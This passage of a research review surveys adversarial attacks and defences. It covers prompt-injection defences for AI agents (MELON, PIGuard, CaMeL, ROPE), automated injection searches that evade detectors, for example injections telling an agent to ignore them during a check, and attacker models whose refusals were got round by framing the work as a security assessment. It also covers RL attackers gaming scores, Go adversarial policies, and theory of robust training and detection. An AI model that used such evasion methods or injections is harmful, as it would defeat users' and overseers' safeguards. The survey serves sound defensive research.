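Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material, and flags an attack if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. It therefore misses injections that work only in the first run. The search attack found such injections by chance and succeeded 76% of the time on one model (Llama 3.3 70B) without any knowledge of MELON. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search soon produced injections that told the agent to ignore them when summarising,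 and the success rate rose to 95%.

Reinforcement learning tends to exploit any flaw in how attacks are scored. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised the score but gave no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Why text defences are harder to test

The gradient is a much poorer guide for attacks on text than for attacks on images, because text is discrete. It predicts the effect of a tiny shift in the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the attacker has to replace the whole word, which can have a very different effect.

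Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient attack on text, gets round this by using the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens (words or pieces of words). It then tries them on the model and keeps the best one. In its original form, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a string of just 20 tokens, whereas PGD can severely reduce an image classifier's accuracy in 20 steps.

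Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how much the gradient helps. They compared GCG with a black-box search in which GPT-5 wrote and revised the injections. On 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, the best version of the search succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24.1% for the best version of GCG. They then replaced GCG's shortlist with random tokens in two AgentDojo settings, where random choice did at least as well as the gradient, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25%.

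The second experiment is the better evidence that gradients help little, because it changes only how the attack picks its tokens. The comparison with black-box search also depends on how well GPT-5 writes injections. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the search for a single injection that works across many tasks succeeded only 10.7% of the time, less than half GCG's rate.

Transfer is weaker too, at least for GCG. Hofer and colleagues found that injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger models from the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker targeting a leading model usually has to query that model directly. Even then, the best black-box attack on GPT-5 succeeded in under 5% of tests. However, at least one attempt worked on 30% of the 80 combinations, which matters more if the attacker can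 keep trying.

Skilled people can still find attacks that these programs miss. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The search attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it also tried, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. This exaggerates the difference because it compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the search, and the other two did worse than it.

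The competition also gives a rough idea of how much a defence slows attackers down. In the one scenario that tested MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. In the scenario for Spotlighting, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with the defence (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). One scenario per defence is too little to rank them, especially since the participants' skill varied widely. But the MELON result suggests that a defence can make successful attacks much harder to find, even when determined attackers eventually find one.

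All this makes a good result for a text defence harder to interpret. Text has no standard attack as reliable as AutoAttack is for images. A defence that survives every automated attack may still fail against a human attacker, and testing it in a competition with hundreds of people is expensive and impossible to repeat exactly.

### Agents and system-level defences

Nasr and colleagues left out system-level defences, an important group that restricts what an agent may do, whatever instructions appear in the text it reads. Some, such as CaMeL, fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so injections were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had selected.

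*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four system-level defences and six others. Its attacker has far less information than the one in the competition. It isn't told which defence is in place or what the user will ask for, and receives only the success rate of each injection. A language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) is given a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some failed, and writes a new injection. The process runs for six rounds. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, across 389 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack.

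| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompting | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filtering | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
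| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

In several rows the adaptive attack does worse than the fixed one because the rules required AutoDojo to produce a new injection even when the fixed attack was better. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the relevant one.

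PIGuard shows most clearly how a filter fails. It scores each sentence and removes those that look like injected instructions. The fixed attack planted an obvious command in a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay, and PIGuard removed almost all of it. AutoDojo instead wrote the attacker's account number into the bill as ordinary payment details, so PIGuard had no command to remove and the agent paid the attacker.

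This kind of attack works best when the user leaves a lot to the agent. Ma and colleagues found that, with PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 17% of the time when the user had given every detail and 54% when the user had simply told the agent to follow a document, such as a to-do list. The 54% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 24 cases built from four user tasks, but attacks on agents without any defence also succeeded more often when the user specified less. This is a problem for anyone selling agents, because the main reason to use one is to hand over the details.

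The system-level defences resisted attacks much better. Neither attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time against CaMeL across the five models that Ma and colleagues tested in full. But CaMeL also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed on GPT-4o-mini from about two-thirds to about a quarter. ROPE, which blocks an action if a sensitive detail such as an account number came from untrusted text, kept most of the agent's usefulness. Four of the six AutoDojo researchers also designed ROPE, so an attack by an independent team would be a better test of it.

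These low rates are only as convincing as the attack that produced them, and AutoDojo's is fairly weak. Against PIGuard, it succeeded at most 28% of the time on any of the five models, while the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, AutoDojo succeeded 1.8% of the time. That model may be very robust, but a stronger attack might still succeed, since GPT-5 Mini also looked immune to the fixed attack until a longer search succeeded 75% of the time. The figures for Progent and DRIFT are particularly uncertain because both rely on a second language model to decide what the agent may do, and AutoDojo, to save money, optimised its injections against a different model from the one in the final test.

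The better argument for CaMeL and ROPE is their design. Both track where each piece of information came from, so rewording an injection should not help as long as their rules are correct. DRIFT asks a language model whether instructions conflict with the user's task, so an attacker can try to change the model's answer by rewording the injection. Against DRIFT, AutoDojo's success rate was more than double the fixed attack's on every model.

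Results on a second set of tasks, AgentDyn, raise more doubts about how practical some of these defences are. Progent had reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, the share was 43.3%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs detailed rules for each setting, and an earlier evaluation had found that agents using it completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

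### AI agents as attackers

If a program can break defences without expert help, attacks take less effort and the shortage of skilled attackers matters less. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on defences of image classifiers. It includes 51 real implementations from published research and 24 defences from a self-study course, which present similar ideas in clean, simple code. An agent receives the code and must alter 1,000 images within a fixed budget. It breaks a defence if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

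The best agent on the real code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences (about 21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises, 18 (75%), but far fewer of the real defences (the paper gives both 6 and 9).

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Gradient masking was a more fundamental obstacle. Human experts had got round it in the ICLR 2018 defences, but the agents never worked out how to do so.

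The scores probably understate what current agents can do, because they date from March 2025 and AI models have become much better at programming since. In 2026, researchers also found that AI agents can devise better attack algorithms than existing ones.

Language models already write most of the automated attacks on other language models, but they have some limitations. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search's attempts, which used encodings, other languages and fake system logs. Safety training can also limit attacking models. Hofer and colleagues found that these models sometimes refused to write an injection, or wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Presenting the work as a security assessment and scoring refusals lower reduced such failures from about 47% to 23% of unsuccessful searches with GPT-5-mini.

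### Go

Attacks also work in the board game Go, which ought to favour the defender because the rules are fixed, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The adversary wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though it is not a good Go player itself. In its most effective strategy, the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones and doesn't detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

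Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained it on hand-constructed positions that resembled the attack. They also alternated, over many rounds, between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it.

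Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic attack. Although the defenders knew which mistake they were trying to remove, KataGo learned to avoid only particular examples of it.

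## Does the way research is done exaggerate the attackers' lead?

Researchers' choices about which defences to attack, which results to publish and what counts as a success could make attackers look further ahead than they are. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards people more for finding weaknesses than for fixing them. Breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions can be enough for an attack paper, but reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attackers without making the model much slower or less accurate.

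One of Zhang's examples is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the gradients that participants share when they train a model together. The attack is often strongest when each gradient comes from a single training example. That setting is enough to demonstrate the attack, but a defence also has to work in more realistic ones. Every new model also gives attackers something new to break, while a good defence may need engineering work or new hardware that a university can't easily provide. Companies that do this work have little reason to publish it, so more defences may be in use than have been published.

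### What the paper counts show

Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy. Without duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Across 15 further surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

The first ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out only the black-box review lowers this to 1.1, and leaving out only the certified-robustness review raises it to 1.9. Zhang acknowledges that the counts may reflect how reviewers present the field, and doesn't treat them as a direct measure of the field's output.

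Even a reliable count of papers would be weak evidence of which side is winning, because one attack paper can cover many defences. Three attack papers covered 32 of the image defences described earlier (ten detectors, nine defences from ICLR 2018 and the thirteen from 2020). Zhang's figures show that the preference for attacks depends on the conference. Attack papers outnumber defence papers by about two to one at security conferences, and by even more at the main computer-vision conferences. But ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each contributed slightly more defence papers than attack papers. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke came from these three conferences, so they probably didn't fail because of hostility to defence papers.

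The complaint about unequal standards also applies poorly to these re-tests. It may well be unfair to expect one defence to work everywhere, but Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence only under the threat model for which its designers had claimed robustness. However peer review is reformed, a claim that no change within a budget will fool a model on a given image is false if one such change does.

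### Do real attackers need invisible changes?

A more serious objection is that the standard tests have little to do with real attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or system where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice. They found none, although they found plausible attackers of several other kinds:

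| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An input that people can't tell from the original | None found |
| An altered input with the same content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a particular payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
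| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, because viewers will put up with a visible change. Papers on adversarial examples often mention a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over, which is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that many people have a financial motive to attack cars this way. Practitioners seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but remarked that the subject "looks futuristic".

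If Gilmer and colleagues are right, breaking a defence at a budget of 8/255 is poor evidence of whether anyone is in danger. They illustrate this with their "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such inputs. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, so about one attempt in eight succeeds.

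However, the objection also undermines the defences that held. Gilmer and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken under its own rules, which let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. When they let the attacker change the background by any amount while leaving the digit legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, typically after about six attempts. Real attackers often have this kind of freedom, so more realistic tests could easily make defences look worse.

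Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with his colleagues about the test set attack and set out his own view in a separate passage. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose a defence costs $a$ points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones. It raises overall accuracy if the share of inputs under attack, $p$, satisfies

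$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For one defence, the break-even share was 7.1%. Choosing a defence this way is sensible but requires an accurate value for $b$. Testing with a weak attack gives too high a value for $b$, which makes the defence look worthwhile when it isn't.

The objection applies mainly to small changes to pixels. Jailbreaks and prompt injections do not have to be invisible, and researchers have demonstrated injections against real products. For language models, the difficulty is measuring the results.

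### Harder problems to define and score

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Position*) warns that another decade of research may bring little progress. An image attack has a clear goal, but a jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something "harmful", which has no formal definition. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer is harmless, which exaggerates the attackers' lead. Evaluations can also understate that lead. If a defence filters a model's answers in much the same way as the judge scores them, it can get a nearly perfect result while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses.

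It isn't always clear what should count as an attack, either. A user can paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also try to build models that stay safe after an attacker has retrained them. An attacker who can change the weights as well as the input could trivially defeat an image classifier by retraining it to give wrong answers. Failures after retraining matter to anyone who releases a model's weights, but they are poor evidence about attackers who can only type messages.

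Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a result. Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking because the attacker often wants a specific action, and a test environment such as AgentDojo can check whether it happened. The injection results in the previous section are therefore more reliable than jailbreak rates that depend on an automated judge.

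Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems, such as robustness to small changes in an image, to advance scientific understanding. Gilmer and colleagues wanted more realistic attackers, which seems to conflict with this advice, but both groups agree that researchers should state their purpose. A demonstration on a real product can show that harm is possible, even if it doesn't measure robustness precisely. Narrow tests can compare two defences precisely, but even the better defence may not protect a product.

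### Why weak tests mislead

The main reply to complaints about unfair standards is that security depends on the worst case. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack gets past it. They think tests against attackers who don't know about the defence are of very limited use. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors included such attackers, but only to show that some detectors failed even against them. By 2019 they regretted not making this clear, and asked researchers not to cite the study to justify such tests.

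Rando and colleagues apply the same reasoning to claims that newer language models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but they think resistance to the best attacks has barely improved.

Better incentives could still improve the tests. Tramèr and colleagues describe the fault in the thirteen evaluations as "methodological rather than technical". The designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers are partly to blame, because they usually present only the final, successful attack. Someone testing a new defence also needs to know how the attackers found it and what they tried first.

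A defence that fails in the worst case can still be useful in practice. Gilmer and colleagues praise an early spam filter that made mistakes but handled deliberately misspelled words, a common trick among spammers at the time. They also point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then train on the attacks. A detector that fails against an adaptive attacker might be useful in that situation. Breaking a defence refutes its designers' claims, but often doesn't show that the defence is useless.

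### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Running the same strong test on every defence can reduce the effect of researchers' choices. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and return to the best image found so far. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

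The two versions of PGD use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, and the other a variant of the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the raw score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 10 and its two closest rivals score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5. A defence therefore can't hide from this loss by inflating its scores, as defensive distillation did with cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack left 89% accuracy and the attack with the new loss left none.

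Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this test into a public leaderboard with fixed budgets. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and publish a lower figure if anyone finds a better attack. They exclude three kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't test reliably:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those using thermometer encoding.
- Models that make random choices when classifying an image.
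- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, as Defense-GAN does.

These rules make the rankings more trustworthy, but they rule out many of the defences that later failed. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of defence.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that follows the rules. One such model had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. Square Attack had already beaten the white-box attacks on this model, which was a warning sign, so AutoAttack now flags any model where this happens.

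*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) shows how much a fixed test such as AutoAttack can miss. Its program searches for an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. In a more extreme case, the randomised defence from *Ensemble everything everywhere* lost most of its robustness under AutoAttack when tested with an adaptive attack, even after the attackers corrected their code.

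A fixed test also gives defenders a target to design against, which is partly why Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. Researchers still rely on AutoAttack and RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack to measure robustness, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. *VanillaBench* also points out that RobustBench's leaderboard includes no undefended models, so it doesn't show how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy.

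### How much of the record the criticism explains

Publication bias could still distort the record, since a researcher who fails to break a defence has little to publish. Croce and Hein's original study is the best check on this, because they ran AutoAttack on a large set of models and reported every result. Of 49 models without randomness, 13 lost more than 10 points of their claimed robust accuracy, and 8 of those lost more than 30. Seven of nine tests on randomised defences also showed a loss of more than 10 points. In total, 20 of 58 tests, or about a third, showed losses that large. The true share could be higher, because AutoAttack misses some weaknesses and several teams didn't supply their models.

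A third is far below the thirteen out of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues found, so the choice of targets probably explains much of why almost every defence seems to fail. It doesn't explain why those thirteen failed within their own threat models, as nearly all their designers accepted, or why so many of the designers had missed attacks that needed only well-known techniques.

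## Is defending a harder problem than attacking?

An attacker needs one input within the budget that the model gets wrong, while a defender needs weights that are right on every input within the budget. Goodfellow and Papernot gave this as one reason defences kept failing in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017). Models usually work well on the tiny fraction of possible inputs they meet in practice, but a robust model has to work on the rest as well. Goodfellow and Papernot also blamed a lack of theory. The attacker solves an optimisation problem whose solutions nobody can describe well, so it is hard to prove that a defence rules them out. They left open whether defence is hopeless or the best strategy would favour the defender, as in cryptography.

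### Robust training in the worst case

Marro and Lombardi turned this logic into a theorem. Write $B(x,\varepsilon)$ for the set of inputs within the budget around $x$. An attack on a network with fixed weights $\theta$ is possible if

$$\exists\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon):\; f_\theta(x') \ne f_\theta(x),$$

where $\exists$ means "there exists". Robust training is possible if

$$\exists\, \theta \;\; \forall\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon):\; f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x),$$

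where $\forall$ means "for all" and $\theta$ must come from a permitted set of weights. Adversarial training has the same nested form, with a minimum over weights outside a maximum over changes.

Complexity theory puts these two problems in different classes. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a very long time. Attacking a network is in NP, because checking an altered image takes one run of the network. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves any of them quickly in every case. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ consists of the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step. It contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, harder problems too.

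Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking a network is NP-complete and that finding robust weights is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. Attacking is like finding a key that opens a given lock, while finding robust weights is like designing a lock that no key on an enormous list will open. Checking the finished lock still requires ruling out every key.

The proof uses networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Combinations of these units can compute any logical formula. Every value of the original input is 1/2 and the budget is also 1/2, so the attacker can set each value anywhere from 0 to 1. A value above 1/2 counts as "true" and any other as "false". The network outputs 0 on the original input and 1 on any other input that makes the formula true. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly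 when some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one does is a classic NP-complete problem.

For robust training, some of the formula's variables become weights, which the defender sets, and the others remain inputs, which the attacker sets. If a formula with one weight $w$ and one input $v$ is "$w$ and $v$ are both true", the defender can block every attack by making $w$ false. If it is "exactly one of $w$ and $v$ is true", the attacker can always succeed by giving $v$ the opposite value to $w$, so no choice of weight is robust. With many variables, the defender has to find weights for which every possible reply by the attacker fails.

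The two classes in the theorem differ only if a widely believed but unproven conjecture related to P ≠ NP is true. The theorem also sets no minimum accuracy, so a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. The proof excludes this trivial answer only by restricting the weights the defender may use.

More importantly, the theorem concerns the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi built their networks for the proof without asking whether ordinary training would produce them. Finding an attack is also hard in the worst case (NP-complete), yet PGD often succeeds in 20 steps. When Marro and Lombardi compared standard attacks with an exact solver on small image networks, the closest adversarial examples the attacks found were, on average, only 2% to 5% further from the original than the closest that exist. Robust training might likewise be easier on real networks than in theory.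 Marro and Lombardi think it is not, because in logic, where the same two classes arise, $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are much harder in practice than NP-complete ones.

That argument from analogy is reasonable, but it explains only part of the record of broken defences. Robust weights may be very hard to find, which would explain why so few defences work. It doesn't explain why designers thought their defences worked, since many had missed attacks that were fairly easy to find.

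### Checking each input as it arrives

The imbalance reverses if the defender checks inputs when the model is in use instead of trying to make the weights robust in advance. Marro and Lombardi demonstrated this with a method they call Counter-Attack. The defender runs an exact attack on each input and flags it if any change within the budget $\varepsilon$ would alter the model's answer.

This works because distance is symmetrical. Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into a misclassified input $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ away. Then $x$ is also at most $\varepsilon$ from $x'$ and gets a different label, so the defender's attack on $x'$ will succeed and the defender will flag $x'$. To get past the check, an attacker needs a larger budget and a wrongly labelled input whose neighbours within $\varepsilon$ all share the same wrong label. The attacker's problem now contains the "for all", and Marro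 and Lombardi proved that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi's experiments used about 45,000 hours of processor-core time, even though the networks had at most about 80,000 weights. A faster, inexact attack can miss adversarial inputs, so its failure to find one doesn't guarantee that none exists. The check also flags genuine inputs on which the model isn't robust. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, at most 46% of unaltered pictures would pass the check and get the right label. Marro and Lombardi therefore present Counter-Attack as a supplement to robust training, with a person or a slower model handling the flagged inputs.

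### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Rejecting adversarial inputs may not be easier than classifying them correctly, though many researchers hoped it would be. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), was early evidence of this. Tramèr (2021) gave a mathematical reason in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He calls a detector robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every change within $\varepsilon$, either rejects the result or labels it correctly. He proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust to changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects an input.

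A detector that is robust at 8/255 can be used to build a classifier that is robust at 4/255. When an attacker changes an image by up to 4/255, the classifier first runs the detector on the altered image and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within 4/255 of it for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the detector must label it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

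The search would take far too long on a real network to be a practical way to build a classifier, but Tramèr uses it to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector had 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, there would be a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance. He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers better than any then known. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the implied accuracy was 75% at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%.

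The detectors' claims could still be true if slow classifiers can be better than fast ones, which Tramèr accepts nobody has ruled out. But he points to evidence that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power, and his method needs no more training data than the original detector. Results for certified defences, which come with proofs, also fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier he cites had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

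Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector works. The Odds are Odd, one of the two detectors that passed, caught none of the adversarial images once attackers adapted to it. The theorem also applies only with a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks or stickers placed on part of an image.

### Who moves first

The attacker usually has the further advantage of moving second, because the defender releases a model and the attacker studies it before choosing a perturbation. Suppose a defender has two classifiers, A and B. For a particular image, one perturbation fools only A and another fools only B. Whoever chooses second, knowing the other's choice, always wins. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each input and keeps the result hidden, each perturbation works half the time, even if the attacker knows both classifiers perfectly.

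*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the inputs are points on a line. Half of the inputs are negative and sit at 0. The other half are positive and split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. Classifier A labels an input positive only if it is to the left of −1/2, and classifier B only if it is to the right of +1/2.

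Each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. Choosing between the two by coin toss reduces the error rate under attack from 100% to 75%. The attacker can move an input at 0 to −1, which fools only A, or to +1, which fools only B, so the attack works half the time. The coin toss doesn't help with inputs at −1 and +1, because the attacker can move them to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. Randomness therefore helps only where different moves fool the two classifiers.

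If the attacker always moves inputs from 0 to +1, the defender can switch permanently to A and reduce the error rate to 50%. The attacker can prevent this by also choosing at random. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, a situation game theorists call a mixed Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues proved under general conditions that the order of moves stops mattering once both sides can randomise. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) had shown in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that if attacks carry even a small penalty, the defender can always do better against the best attack on a fixed classifier by switching to a different classifier. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case.

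Pinot and colleagues also reported that their mixture kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The 55% is only an upper bound, and randomised defences such as random resizing and padding have a poor record. There are at least three reasons why the theory has seldom delivered in practice:

- The random versions of a model tend to share weaknesses. An attacker who averages the gradient over many draws can find a perturbation that fools most of them, and the frequent success of transfer attacks suggests that even separately trained networks have a lot of weaknesses in common.
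- The theorems show that a good mixture exists, but finding it is difficult. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes earlier methods as impractical or infeasible for this problem. Some have to store every strategy that either side has used, which takes too much memory on large datasets.
- An attacker who fails can try again and get a new draw. Even against an ideal coin toss, four attempts succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%.

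### Repeated attempts

The same calculation makes many robustness figures look worse. If a model has robust accuracy $r$ and an attacker makes $k$ independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - r^k.$$

At 70% robust accuracy, four attempts succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^4 = 1 - 0.2401$, or about 76%.

| Robust accuracy | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
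|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 76% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 34% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and often they are not. Robust accuracy already allows for the worst permitted change to each image. If a fixed model has a true robust accuracy of 70%, then 70% of the images are safe from every permitted change. An attacker who has to use one particular image therefore has a 30% chance that it is vulnerable, however often they try. Trying again on the same image can help if the 70% was measured with only one attack, because a different attack may find a change that the first one missed.

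The formula fits an attacker who can choose from many unrelated images, such as someone who needs to get any one of several banned images past a filter. If the images are similar, their weaknesses probably are too, which lowers the chance of success. An attacker with a copy of the model can test every image in private and submit only one that works.

If a model makes random choices, retrying an attack on the same image can help, but the formula can still overstate how much. Suppose that attacks succeed 60% of the time on half of the images and never on the other half, for an average of 30%. Four attempts on one randomly chosen image then succeed with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.4^4)$, or about 49%, well below the 76% that the formula gives. A developer who wants to know how well a model withstands persistent attackers therefore has to measure repeated attempts directly.

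### Can cryptography help the defender?

Cryptography depends on attackers having limited computing power, so a code can be secure even if someone with unlimited time could break it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier could be safe in the same way, with adversarial examples that nobody can find in a reasonable time. They proved that this is possible for at least some tasks.

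Their method starts from any task with a vulnerable classifier and attaches a digital signature to each input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce this short string, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The new classifier rejects an input if the signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input also has to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The public key comes with the input, so an attacker might instead substitute their own key. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the key with an error-correcting code, so replacing it takes more changes than the attacker is allowed.

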